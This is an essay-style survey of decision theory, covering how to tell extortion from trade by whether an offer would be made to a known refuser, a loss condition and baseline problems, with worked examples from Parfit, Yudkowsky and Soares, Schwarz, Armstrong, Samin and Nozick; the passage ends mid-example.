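# Telling extortion from trade by asking whether the offer would be made to someone who refuses

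## Choosing policies, and why refusing threats can pay

Extortion and trade both begin with a conditional proposal, in which one party, the offerer, commits to an action that depends on what another party, the target, does. A kidnapper will free a hostage if the family pays, and a baker will hand over a loaf if the customer pays. People easily tell such cases apart, but a general definition that separates them is hard to write.

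Telling extortion from trade matters in decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm or a machine) should choose, given what it believes and wants. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should refuse extortion even when giving in looks better, but should still accept trades. An agent can follow that advice only if it can tell which kind of proposal it has received.

The advice depends on choosing a policy, a rule for what an agent does in every situation she might meet, rather than a single act. Choosing a policy in advance differs little from choosing acts one at a time unless others can anticipate the agent. If they can, her policy affects which situations she ends up in, and the best policy may include acts that look foolish when the time comes to perform them.

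### Three decision theories and Parfit's hitchhiker

A thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates this. The numbers here come from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

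Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that will cause the best outcome. A CDT agent who has reached the city gains nothing by paying, so she would keep the money. She knows this in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves without her. Suppose the driver rescues 99 out of 100 people who would pay and one out of 100 who would not. The expected cost is then 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for a policy of paying, and 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for a policy of keeping the money.

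Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work first appeared. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this policy as the best mapping from observations to actions, judged by the agent's prior beliefs. A UDT agent who has reached the city pays because it still considers how its policy would affect it in the desert.

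Dai applied the theory to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle already known on the forum. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent who starts with $100 and has seen heads come up can only lose by paying. But a policy of paying leaves her with an average of $5,050 over the two results, while a policy of refusing leaves her with $100. A UDT agent therefore pays, even though she knows the coin came up heads.

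Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), the view that an agent should choose as if setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. They compare the agent and her predictor to two working calculators that display the same answer to the same sum, although no signal passes between them. The driver's forecast is likewise a second run of the agent's reasoning. When she imagines keeping the money, she must also imagine that the driver predicted it, so she pays.

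UDT and FDT differ in detail. An agent using UDT treats its choice as evidence about what predictors have done, while one using FDT works out which things in the world depend on its decision procedure. For simplicity, Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a choice among acts, but they prefer a version that chooses among policies. They expect the difference between the two versions to matter only in some problems with several agents.

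FDT also has a central unsolved problem, which its inventors acknowledge. A procedure that in fact outputs "pay" could not have output anything else, just as a sum could not have had a different answer, and nobody has a general method for working out what would have followed if it had. The problem is greatest when the predictor is crude. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds that FDT applies most clearly when the predictor models the agent's decision function extremely accurately, and less clearly when the predictor sorts people into categories and goes by how earlier members behaved. Real extortionists probably rely more often on categories, guessing that people of a certain kind tend to pay.

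### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing severe future suffering, gives a simple example of a threat in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and each values money in proportion to its amount. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
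|---|---|---|
| Alice predicts that Bob will pay, threatens him, and he pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice predicts that Bob will refuse, and makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, and she presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, and she leaves the button alone | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Suppose Alice has made the threat and Bob follows CDT. Paying leaves him with $9,000. Refusing leaves him with nothing if Alice presses the button and $10,000 if she does not. He does better by paying whenever he thinks the chance of her pressing it is above one in ten, so he pays if the threat is credible. Alice can work this out beforehand, which gives her a reason to threaten him.

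Now suppose Bob has a policy of refusing, and Alice knows it. She would lose $500 if she carried out a threat and gain nothing if she backed down, so she leaves him alone. He keeps his $10,000, which is $1,000 more than he would have if he paid. This can work even if Alice isn't certain that Bob will refuse. If a refusal would commit her to pressing the button, a threat earns her $1,000 when Bob pays and costs her $500 when he doesn't, so it is worth making only if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that he will pay.

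Alice's mistakes affect whether Bob should adopt a policy of refusing. Suppose she always threatens people she expects to pay, always carries out her threats, and mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. A policy of refusing then costs Bob *e* × $10,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs him $1,000, so refusing is better if *e* is below one in ten. This threshold is the demand divided by the damage, as it was under CDT. But under CDT Bob compares it with the probability that Alice will press the button now that she has threatened him, and when choosing a policy he compares it with the probability that she will threaten someone who refuses.

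The example leaves out reputation, which gives even a CDT agent a reason to refuse. Baumann points to the United States' public policy of not paying ransoms to terrorists, where each payment could encourage another kidnapping. Refusing now to discourage later threats is ordinary causal reasoning. The theories differ on a threat that will never recur and that nobody else will hear about.

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing. If she followed CDT, she would not press it, and if Bob knew that, he could ignore her threat. Baumann likewise observes that purely causal threateners may be unable to commit to a threat, for the same reason that they cannot commit to paying Parfit's driver. Choosing a policy can solve Alice's problem as well as Bob's. In an example on LessWrong, a woman promises to beat up a man if he steals from her. Under UDT, it can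 be rational for her to be someone who keeps that promise, because a would-be thief who foresees the beating is deterred, so she seldom has to carry it out.

The reasoning that protects targets can thus also help whoever makes the offer, and Baumann sees no obvious winner even between two agents who can read each other's source code. Bob's refusal protects him only if Alice bases her decision to threaten him on a prediction of his response. If she had committed to threatening him whatever he does, his refusal would not deter her.

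### The blackmail letter and Schwarz's objection

Yudkowsky and Soares remove Alice's credibility problem by having a program carry out the threat. In their "mechanical blackmail", an agent receives a letter from a blackmailer who holds information that would cost each of them $1,000,000 if it came out. She has started a program that will publish the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop it herself. She predicts the agent perfectly, and starts the program only if the agent would pay on receiving the letter.

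A CDT agent pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent considers how the blackmailer would respond to each possible output of her decision procedure. If it outputs "pay" on seeing such a letter, the blackmailer foresees this, sends the letter and collects $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that and doesn't send the letter. She therefore refuses, and a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends her one.

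Yudkowsky and Soares then consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009. A policy of refusing costs $900 on average, against $1,000 for paying, so the FDT agent refuses even with the letter in her hand and the program running. The break-even error rate is 0.1 per cent, again the demand divided by the damage. Above that rate, an FDT agent pays. (The paper's figure for the case where the agent pays is 0.011 per cent, presumably a slip for 0.11.) An FDT agent therefore has no rule against giving in to blackmail, and refuses only when a policy of refusing costs less on average.

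Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the result is absurd. Suppose that an indiscretion would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting people. You are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again, so refusing sends no useful signal. Schwarz says that of course you should pay. He accepts that people who refuse seldom receive such demands, but considers this irrelevant because you have already received one, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

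How serious this objection is for FDT depends on the blackmailer's error rate, which Schwarz leaves open. If the ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay the dollar only when the blackmailer mistakes refusers for payers less than once in a million cases. If the blackmailer errs more often than that, she pays like everyone else. But Schwarz can stipulate a predictor as accurate as he likes, and at some level of reliability FDT does require a person to accept ruin to save a dollar.

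Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that FDT agents end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on who is being compared. CDT agents do far better among people who already hold a blackmail letter, though FDT agents may do better among all people, including the many who never receive a letter because blackmailers expect them to refuse. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might gain over a lifetime from being FDT agents. A commenter on his post objected that an FDT agent would never receive a letter if the predictor were perfect, and would rarely receive one if it were imperfect. Schwarz replied that he had imperfect predictors in mind, and that it is better to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, however they came about, though he could not prove that this was the right test.

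Neither side has changed its view much since. Levinstein and Soares published a version of FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, as *Cheating Death in Damascus*. But Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a long-running split between a rationalist community that takes the theory very seriously and academic decision theorists who do not.

As *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* observes, everyone agrees that a person who could bind herself before any threat arrived should bind herself to refuse a near-perfect predictor. They disagree about whether refusal is still rational for someone who never bound herself and has now received the threat. Schwarz offers another way to build an agent that resists blackmail, which is to keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. If Bob had enough pride to count submitting to Alice as a loss of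 more than $9,000, he would refuse her by ordinary causal reasoning, and she would have no reason to threaten him.

### What a blanket refuser loses

A binding promise, a proud temperament and FDT all leave open which proposals to refuse. Bob's pride should make him refuse when Alice threatens him with the button, but it shouldn't stop him from paying for bread.

The simplest policy, refusing every conditional proposal, would protect an agent from blackmailers, but it is a bad policy because the agent could not buy anything either. Suppose that Alice has no button but can mend Bob's roof. The work would cost her $500 and be worth $10,000 to him, and she asks for $1,000. If he accepts, he is $9,000 better off and she gains $500. If she knows that he refuses all proposals, she will not make this one, and both lose the benefit.

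The agent also cannot tell extortion from trade by comparing the sums. Parfit's driver and the mechanical blackmailer each ask for $1,000. An agent who would not pay the driver loses $1,000,000, as does an agent who has the blackmailer's letter and does not pay. Under FDT, the agent pays the driver but refuses the blackmailer, because a driver who foresees a refusal leaves her to die, while a blackmailer who foresees one leaves her alone. Baumann notes more generally that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from a trade, since in both, two parties settle on a payment that leaves each better off than the worst case. One suggestion for telling them apart is that extortion is an offer made only because the target would give in.

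Extortion is even harder to tell from trade when the parties cannot communicate. In acausal trade, each party acts on a prediction of what the other does. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* gives the example of two agents, one that values time and one that values space. If the first has plenty of space, it can do little for its own goal but a lot for the other's. It helps if it expects that the other would return the favour on finding itself with plenty of time. Neither can check what the other does or punish it for cheating, so the arrangement holds only because each can predict whether the other plans to cheat, and withholds its help if so. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that CDT agents will not cooperate with anyone whose decisions have no causal link to their own, and that it would be foolish for others to cooperate with them.

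One way to predict an agent is to simulate it by running a detailed copy and watching what the copy does. This complicates the agent's own reasoning, because the copy has the same thoughts and may be unable to tell that it is a copy. LessWrong points out that an agent using CDT can reach UDT's answer in counterfactual mugging if it assigns some probability to being the copy, because the copy's choice causes what the predictor does next. A simulator can also reward or punish the copies, so it may use a simulation to make an offer or a threat as well as a prediction. No one states the proposal in such a case, so the agent has to infer all of it, including whether it is a threat, from what the simulator would do if the agent's policy were different.

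## The view that extortion is an offer made only because the target would give in

The suggestion that extortion is an offer made only because the target would give in generalises from Bob's case, where Alice threatened him only because he might pay. In the LessWrong reference page *Blackmail / Extortion*, Ravid and Raemon use "extortion" for threatening people to get something from them, and "blackmail" for extortion in which the threat is to publish information. Other LessWrong writers often call both "blackmail".

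### The dependence condition

The discussion under *Implicit extortion*, a post about targets who learn to pay without noticing that anyone is extorting them, includes a defence of this view. A sceptical reader compares giving in to a threat with carrying an umbrella, arguing that in both cases a person learns what happens if she doesn't and decides accordingly. The reply is that a threat "occurs because the person making the threat expects you to change your behavior", while rain falls whether or not anyone has an umbrella. Someone who never pays may therefore get fewer threats.

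To state this formally, suppose that the target has either a policy of yielding to a given offer or a policy of refusing it, and that the offerer knows which. Let O(yield) be 1 if the offerer makes the offer to a target who would yield, and 0 if not. Let O(refuse) be the same for a target who would refuse. The dependence condition is that the offerer would not make the offer to a target it knew would refuse:

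O(yield) = 1 and O(refuse) = 0

The one-condition test calls an offer extortion whenever someone makes it only because the target would give in. Alice's threat meets this condition. So does the letter in mechanical blackmail, because the blackmailer sends it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

The test is appealing largely because it depends only on what the offerer would do. Nobody has to decide what the target deserves, who has a right to what, or whether the offerer is causing a harm or merely withholding a benefit. The test also explains why refusing works, since a policy of refusal prevents offers that would be made only because the target would give in. And it doesn't seem to classify ordinary trade as extortion. A baker would still put bread on the shelf with a price beside it even if a particular passer-by would never buy any.

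### Why the condition also catches sellers

The baker passes the test only because every customer sees the same price label, but many sellers approach people one at a time. Suppose a bookseller offers to order a book that costs $20 and is worth $30 to the customer. Explaining the offer takes a few minutes, so he doesn't make it to people he knows will never buy. Here too O(yield) is 1 and O(refuse) is 0, so the one-condition test classifies the bookseller as an extortionist.

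By the same test, Alice is extorting Bob when she offers to mend his roof, and Parfit's driver is extorting the people in the desert, since the driver rescues only those who would pay. The desert case is one of the examples Yudkowsky and Soares use to recommend FDT, but an FDT agent who refused every offer that met the dependence condition would die there.

The dependence condition shows that refusing would make an offer go away, but not whether the target should want it to.

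### Adding the loss condition

A predicted refusal costs the agent in the desert her life, but spares the blackmailer's target. The repaired test takes account of this difference.

Let v(yield) be how well the target does, by its own values, if it receives the offer and yields. Let v(refuse) be how well it does if it receives the offer and refuses, and v(none) how well it does if the offerer never makes the offer. The loss condition is that the target does worse by yielding than if the offer had never been made:

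v(yield) < v(none)

The two-condition test calls an offer extortion only when both the dependence and loss conditions hold. When Alice threatens Bob, v(yield) is $9,000, v(refuse) is $0 and v(none) is $10,000. The loss condition holds because Bob is $1,000 worse off if he yields than if Alice had never threatened him. The loss condition fails for the bookseller's customer, who is $10 better off if she buys than if the bookseller had never spoken to her.

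A target does better with a known policy of refusing than with one of yielding exactly when both conditions hold. Suppose that once the offer has arrived, the target does better by yielding. (If it doesn't, it should refuse even under CDT.) A target with a policy of yielding gets v(yield). If the target has a policy of refusing, the result depends on the offerer. An offerer who makes the offer anyway leaves the target with v(refuse), which is less than v(yield). An offerer who makes no offer leaves it with v(none), which is more than v(yield) exactly when the loss condition holds.

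The loss condition is not enough by itself. A bully who threatens everyone, including people he knows will refuse, makes his targets worse off, but a policy of refusing does not stop him.

The argument assumes that the offerer predicts perfectly. If it mistakes refusers for yielders with probability *e*, and always carries out its threats, refusing pays when

*e* < (v(none) − v(yield)) / (v(none) − v(refuse))

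This is the demand divided by the damage, which for Bob was one in ten.

### Three statements of the repaired test

The pieces of the two-condition test appear in several places, with different emphases. Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* sets out a game in which an extorter can leave things as they are, which Armstrong calls the default, or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter decides whether to carry out the threat. Armstrong requires that:

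- surrender is the best outcome for the extorter;
- surrender is worse for the victim than the default;
- carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either backing down or the default;
- carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

Alice's threat to Bob meets all four requirements.

The last requirement separates extortion from hard bargaining. Armstrong notes that people negotiating a trade also threaten each other constantly, because each offer carries an implicit threat to walk away. But a bookseller who walks away leaves the customer where she started. Armstrong adds that the extorter makes the threat only to force a surrender, which is the dependence condition in informal terms.

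A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed replacing the default with a test based on what others know about the target. The target is better off in extortion if others know that it won't respond, and better off in trade if they know that it will. The commenter thought this was the most promising route to a formal distinction, but warned that nobody yet understood decision theory well enough to state it cleanly. Armstrong's framework and this proposal lead to a dispute over whether "what would have happened otherwise" is just another name for the default.

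A reply under *Implicit extortion* gives a shorter version: "if other people expect you to pay extorters then you are worse off", whereas you are better off if they expect you to pay trading partners. This comparison can replace both conditions as long as expectations are accurate. When they are not, a target's reputation can differ from its policy. If Alice wrongly takes Bob for a payer, she threatens him as she would a payer, and he loses everything when he refuses.

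Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, defines a "technical threat" as an offer that meets two separate conditions. The offerer would lose its reason for making the offer if it learned that the target was the sort to refuse, and the target would do better, by its own values, if the offer had never been made. The definition comes from an argument about whether future simulators could buy mercy from an AI, where Soares applies it to an AI with one particular kind of values. Because the second condition depends on the target's values, the same offer can be a technical threat to one target and a trade to another.

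### Five offers under both tests

The table applies both tests to Alice's threat and four everyday offers. The lender is owed $200,000 and could recover $190,000 by selling the house. The landlord has another tenant waiting who would pay the same rent.

| Offer | What the offerer does if it knows the target will refuse | How the target does by yielding, compared with no offer | One-condition test | Two-condition test |
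|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice will destroy Bob's money unless he pays $1,000 | Leaves him alone | $1,000 worse | Extortion | Extortion |
| A bookseller offers a $20 book that is worth $30 to the customer | Makes no offer | $10 better | Extortion | Not extortion |
| A lender will repossess a house unless the borrower pays | Repossesses it | Better, since she keeps the house | Not extortion | Not extortion |
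| A landlord will evict a tenant unless he pays the rent | Evicts him and re-lets the flat | Better, since he keeps the flat | Not extortion | Not extortion |
| An aunt offers her nephew a present worth $50 to him | Buys no present | $50 better | Extortion | Not extortion |

Gifts are the clearest case in which the one-condition test fails. An aunt would stop buying her nephew presents if she knew he would send them all back, so her offer depends on his accepting it and would be extortion under the test. Yet she asks for nothing in return, and he has no reason to wish she would stop.

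The lender and the landlord narrowly pass the one-condition test. A lender who is certain that a borrower will never pay might repossess the house without writing to her first. The demand would then depend on her being willing to pay, and the one-condition test would count the lender as an extortionist for offering her a way to keep her home. The two-condition test gives the same result whether or not the lender writes first, because the chance to pay leaves the borrower better off.

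Both tests need to look beyond the payoffs on offer, as the example of a noisy neighbour shows. Suppose one man plays loud music because he enjoys it, and offers to turn it down for $10. Another man has no interest in music, and plays it loudly only so that people will pay him $10 to stop. Their neighbours face the same choice between noise and paying for quiet. But the music lover would keep playing to someone who never paid, so he is selling something his neighbour wants, whereas the other man would leave such a person in peace. A neighbour who pays the music lover is better off than without the offer, while one who pays the other man is worse off than if the music had never started.

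The sceptic commenting on *Implicit extortion* offers some harder cases and points out that in all of them people pay because they expect to be better off than if they didn't. One is a hamburger that the customer gets only for $5, which is like the bookseller's offer by both the dependence condition and common sense. Another is a demand for $60, without which someone will put a lock on your storage unit. This resembles the landlord's demand if it comes from the company that rents out the unit and the $60 is the rent, but Alice's if it comes from a stranger with a padlock. The last is a hint that a latte may get a little less care if the customer doesn't tip, and its wording doesn't show the barista's motive. If the barista doesn't feel like making an effort for people who never tip, a policy of not tipping gains the customer nothing, but if the barista spoils the coffee only to bring in tips,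 that policy may get her a decent coffee.

### Lenders and landlords who act in their own interest

The mortgage case comes from the discussion under Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, which advises agents to respond to threats in a way that gives others no reason to make them. Samin says an agent that knows nothing about the other party's payoffs should not give in. A reader replies that this needs a caveat for cases where carrying out the "threat" would leave the offerer no worse off than never having made it, because the offerer is then only promising to act in their own interest. For example, someone who ignored every demand of the form "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" would soon lose their home.

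The idea that carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off is much older. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg observes that carrying out a threat is usually harmful to the threatener, or even irrational, which makes the threat implausible. The threatener has to make the victim believe it anyway. A lender who is owed $200,000 and can get $190,000 by selling the house doesn't have this problem, because the borrower already expects the lender to repossess.

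This loss is related to the dependence condition, because an offerer who would lose by carrying out a threat has no reason to threaten someone who will refuse. But an offer can meet the dependence condition without it. Suppose Alice lost nothing by pressing her button. By the reader's caveat, her demand would no longer be a threat, although she would still be demanding $1,000 for leaving Bob's savings alone. The mortgage case is different because the lender gains by repossessing. If Alice neither gained nor lost by pressing the button, she would still have no reason to single Bob out except the hope that he would pay.

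Samin accepts the point about lenders and applies it to rent. On this account, agents using theories like FDT pay their rent because the landlord would otherwise evict them to collect rent from someone else. If the landlord would evict them only to frighten them into paying, they should refuse. Samin also requires that nobody has deliberately given the landlord such preferences to make tenants pay. Without this condition, an extortionist could evade the test by arranging to enjoy carrying out threats.

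The mortgage case is harder when repossession would cost the lender money. Suppose house prices have collapsed and evicting the borrower would cost more than the house would fetch. The lender might then let her stay if it knew she would never pay. Taken by itself, the demand for payment now meets both conditions for extortion, since the lender might make it only because she would pay, and she would do better without it. But a lender who had known from the start that she would never pay would not have lent her the money. She is like the agent whom Parfit's driver has already brought to the city. If the offer is the whole arrangement, in which the lender advances the money and she repays it, she is better off than if it had never been made, so it is a trade under the two-condition test. A UDT agent repays the loan because she chooses her policy as if she had not yet received it.

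Some demands that sound like threats give the recipient useful information. A company might tell a supplier that it will switch to another supplier unless it gets a 5 per cent price cut. If the company has found a rival supplier that charges 5 per cent less, the current supplier benefits from the warning, because otherwise it would have lost the customer without a chance to respond. If the company has no better supplier and would lose by leaving, the current supplier would be better off if the company knew that the supplier never gives in to such demands.

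Extortionists have a reason to blur the difference between extortion and trade. Bandits who demand half of a farmer's wheat will do better if the farmer believes that they would happily kill him and take all of it. If they would, he is better off handing over half, and a policy of refusing would get him killed. If they are bluffing, the same policy might keep them away. The test identifies what the farmer needs to know about the bandits, but he has to learn it from people who want to deceive him.

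### What the test is for

The two-condition test identifies offers that a target can profitably discourage by having a known policy of refusal. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a similar asymmetry, in which giving in to extortion encourages other people to extort you, while making a successful bargain encourages them to trade with you. That effect works through reputation, so it depends on what others observe. The two-condition test extends the idea to a single offer that nobody else hears about, provided the offerer can predict the target's response.

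The test is about strategy, and its answer can differ from a moral judgement. Suppose a police officer tells a kidnapper that she will shoot him if he kills his hostage. The warning would be pointless if she knew that nothing would deter him, and he would do better, by his own values, if she never gave it. It therefore meets both conditions for extortion, and the kidnapper would benefit from a reputation for being impossible to deter. Most people would still call the warning legitimate. Baumann puts this kind of retaliation in its own category, and suggests that people accept it for the practical reason that most of them gain from its existence. Armstrong likewise says that you can extort someone into treating you fairly, and that many boycotts by the civil rights movement would count as extortion, depending on the default.

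Samin concludes that a criminal punishment that exists only to change people's behaviour is a threat that would not work on smarter agents. Locking up a thief to prevent further thefts is different, because it makes sense whether or not the prospect of prison deters anyone. By the two-condition test, a would-be thief should want to be someone on whom such threats don't work, but the test gives nobody else a reason to want him to be like that.

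The target need not always refuse. Samin advises giving in just rarely enough that the other side would have done better by not making the threat. Alice's threat is worth making only if the chance that Bob pays is above one in three, so he could pay slightly less often than that and she would still lose on average by threatening him. In some games an agent can almost always give in. Samin considers two drivers heading towards each other. Each loses 100 points in a crash, earns 5 by holding course while the other swerves, and earns 2 under a fair arrangement. If one driver commits to holding course, the other can swerve 97 per cent of the time, because crashing the other 3 per cent of the time brings the first driver's average below 2.

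Samin uses the same method on bad terms of trade, which the two-condition test doesn't classify as extortion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and neither gets anything if the other rejects it. An offer of $4 leaves the second player better off than no offer, so it isn't extortion. But a player who accepts anything above zero invites an offer of $1. Samin's answer is to accept $4 with a probability slightly below five in six. The proposer, who would keep $6 if the offer were accepted, then expects slightly less than the $5 from an even split.

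Yet a demand for an even split can also meet both conditions if we treat the proposer as the target. Without the demand, the proposer could keep $9. And if the second player knew that the proposer would never offer more than $1, she would have no reason to make the demand and would do better to take the dollar. A proposer therefore gains by being known as stubborn, just as the second player does. Each side can regard the other's firmness as extortion, and the test gives neither a reason to back down. We would need a view about which division is fair to say that only one of them is entitled to refuse.

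The test also requires the target to recognise that someone is making an offer. *Implicit extortion* describes a manipulator who never announces a threat but does damage whenever the target fails to do what the manipulator wants. The post is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats those that have brought higher rewards. In its example, the manipulator asks the program for $100 on ten occasions. Each refusal leads to an attack that costs the manipulator $500 and the program $150. The program has learned to pay, but it still tries refusing one time in ten. The manipulator collects $900, spends $500 on the one attack and keeps $400. With these figures, the manipulator profits as long as the program refuses less than one time in six.

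The program loses $1,050 over the ten occasions. If the manipulator had known that the program would never pay, each attack would have wasted $500, and the program would probably have lost nothing. Both conditions for extortion hold. But the program has learned only that refusing costs $150 on average and paying costs $100, and on those figures paying is correct. According to the post, UDT typically avoids extortion because it accounts for the link between being disposed to give in and being extorted. An agent that doesn't know it is facing extortion cannot use that link.

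The manipulator can even begin with a trade, for example by paying the program $20 every time the program sends $10. It can then gradually reduce the payment towards $10 and, once the program is in the habit of sending money, start punishing it when it doesn't. The early exchanges leave the program better off than if the manipulator had never appeared, and the later ones leave it worse off. Throughout, the program gets better results when it sends money than when it doesn't.

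## The view that the test hides an unsettled baseline

The loss condition compares yielding with what would have happened if the offerer had never made the offer. This is easy to work out for Bob, who would still have his $10,000 without Alice's threat. In other cases the parties disagree about what would have happened, or describe it in whatever way helps them. Sceptics conclude that the two-condition test takes for granted the hardest part of the question, because it needs a baseline, the situation against which a proposal counts as making the target better or worse off, and nobody has said how to find one.

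### Armstrong's search for a line without a default

Stuart Armstrong's four requirements for extortion include a default, but he hoped to distinguish threats from offers without relying on one. In *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013), where he expressed this hope, he also wanted decision theories that resist blackmail but can still negotiate.

Richard Kennaway, a commenter, replied with a version of the loss condition, adding that someone who turns down an ordinary offer is back where she started. Kennaway considered the baseline an objective fact, the state of things before the negotiation. Vladimir Nesov objected that things may already be changing at that point. If a landslide is heading for your uninsured house, the state before the negotiation includes the coming loss of the house. We would then need to know why an opponent who is about to act differs from a landslide.

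Armstrong's counterexamples involve a baron and a countess. She owns the left one of a pair of winged sandals, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The baron rushes to a shop and buys the right sandal, which he doesn't want, to sell to her for more. Suppose the shop charges $20, the sandal is worth $100 to her, and he asks for $60. She gains $40 if she buys it from him, but if he had stayed at home, she could have bought it from the shop and gained $80. He would not have bought it if he had known that she would refuse to deal with him. Both conditions hold, so the test counts him as an extortionist. But if we start from the moment when he owns the sandal and names his price, his offer makes her $40 better off, and the test counts him as a trader. Kennaway thought that this kind of dealing was not blackmail, whatever else it was, and noted that English law no longer forbids it.

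*Extortion and trade negotiations* includes examples in which the parties disagree about the default, so that returning to what one side considers normal is a loss for the other. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. For the Soviets, the default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. When a company wants to cut pay, its union may treat the existing wage as the default, while the managers argue that wages should follow the fortunes of a declining industry.

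Some baselines are too bleak to be useful. Armstrong imagines two people, one with water and one with food, who will both die unless they trade. Any terms are better for both than death, so no demand would meet the loss condition. Yet neither expects to die, and an outcome that will never happen is an odd baseline for a deal. Armstrong still held in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* that extortion and trade offers differ little except in their default.

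### Doing nothing as the baseline

Nesov had earlier considered the most natural baseline, doing nothing, in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010). People have an idea of what doing nothing would be, and judge other actions as better or worse than that. A blackmailer leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than if he had done nothing, whereas in normal bargaining both options are better for you than if the other party had done nothing.

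Nesov was not satisfied with this. Once someone has made a demand, doing nothing is no longer a possible outcome, and it isn't obvious why an impossible outcome should affect your choice. But if we ignore it, we can't tell refraining from harm apart from doing good, so leaving your car intact would count as a charitable gift.

The commenters found cases where doing nothing is the wrong comparison. If a child is drowning and a passer-by will rescue him only for $1,000, the passer-by threatens only to do nothing, but many people would call this blackmail. When firefighters strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. Other sellers deliberately make things worse without anyone calling them extortionists. One commenter mentioned nineteenth-century railway companies that fitted third-class carriages with uncomfortable benches so that passengers would pay for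 second class. Under the two-condition test this was extortion, because the companies would have had no reason to choose hard benches if no passenger would ever have paid more, and a passenger who upgraded to escape them would have been better off with a comfortable third class.

Nesov suggested that "blackmail" may just be what it feels like to have an intuition against cooperating, for reasons you cannot see. A commenter in the 2013 discussion compared it to rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game, and Nesov found this explanation satisfactory. If it is right, the label comes after the decision and cannot guide it. But this is mainly a claim about how people use the word, and they could use it loosely even if there were a real difference between demands that would be made to a known refuser and those that would not.

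### Nozick's moral baseline

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a more developed account in a 1969 essay on coercion. He held that a threat makes the consequences of some act worse for the recipient than they would have been in the normal or expected course of events, and an offer makes them better. "Expected" covers both what usually happens and what morality requires. Where the two differ, Nozick uses whichever the recipient prefers.

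Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer. But morality requires that there be no beatings at all, and because the slave would prefer that, Nozick counts the proposal as a threat. The same rule can also make custom the baseline. If an addict's regular dealer refuses to sell him drugs as usual unless he beats someone up, the dealer is threatening him, because the addict prefers the usual arrangement.

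In an example from Armstrong's *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, whether an offer is blackmail depends on custom. Two partners have to do the laundry and the dishes, and the laundry is more work. If they haven't settled who does what, one of them can say "if you do the dishes I will do the laundry" without blackmailing the other. But if everyone assumes that the woman will do the laundry, and she says she won't unless the man does the dishes, the commenter who proposed the example calls it blackmail, even though the chores are the same. Ellsberg's lecture on blackmail avoids such distinctions by counting both blackmail and deterrence as coercion, since both use threats to influence a choice.

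A decision theorist who adopted Nozick's baseline would get an answer that fits ordinary judgements about the drowning child and the slave. Norms are also public, which makes people's responses easier to predict. If everyone knows that rescuers may not charge, a passer-by can expect people to refuse his price. Armstrong similarly argues that, for defaults in general, having one matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their behaviour once they know what it is.

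However, the target can no longer use Nozick's classification to decide what to do. If the owner beats the slave out of habit, he will go on doing so whether or not the slave is known to refuse such bargains. A slave who refused every proposal that Nozick calls a threat would be beaten and gain nothing. Likewise, if the passer-by really would let the child drown, the child will die under a policy of refusing to pay. Nozick was explaining when one person coerces another, which bears on freedom and responsibility, and an account of coercion can be right without identifying the demands that refusal prevents. Nozick's classification also requires parties who share a morality or a history. Two agents who trade acausally without having met have no normal course of events to use as a baseline.

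### The household-chores ultimatum

A case from LessWrong shows that the baseline can matter even to someone who cares only about strategy. Carol and Dan share a flat and care almost equally about keeping it clean, but Carol has always done all the cleaning. She tells Dan that she will go on strike unless he does half. Dan realises too late that he should have made it clear that he would never do housework, since she would then have had no reason to try this.

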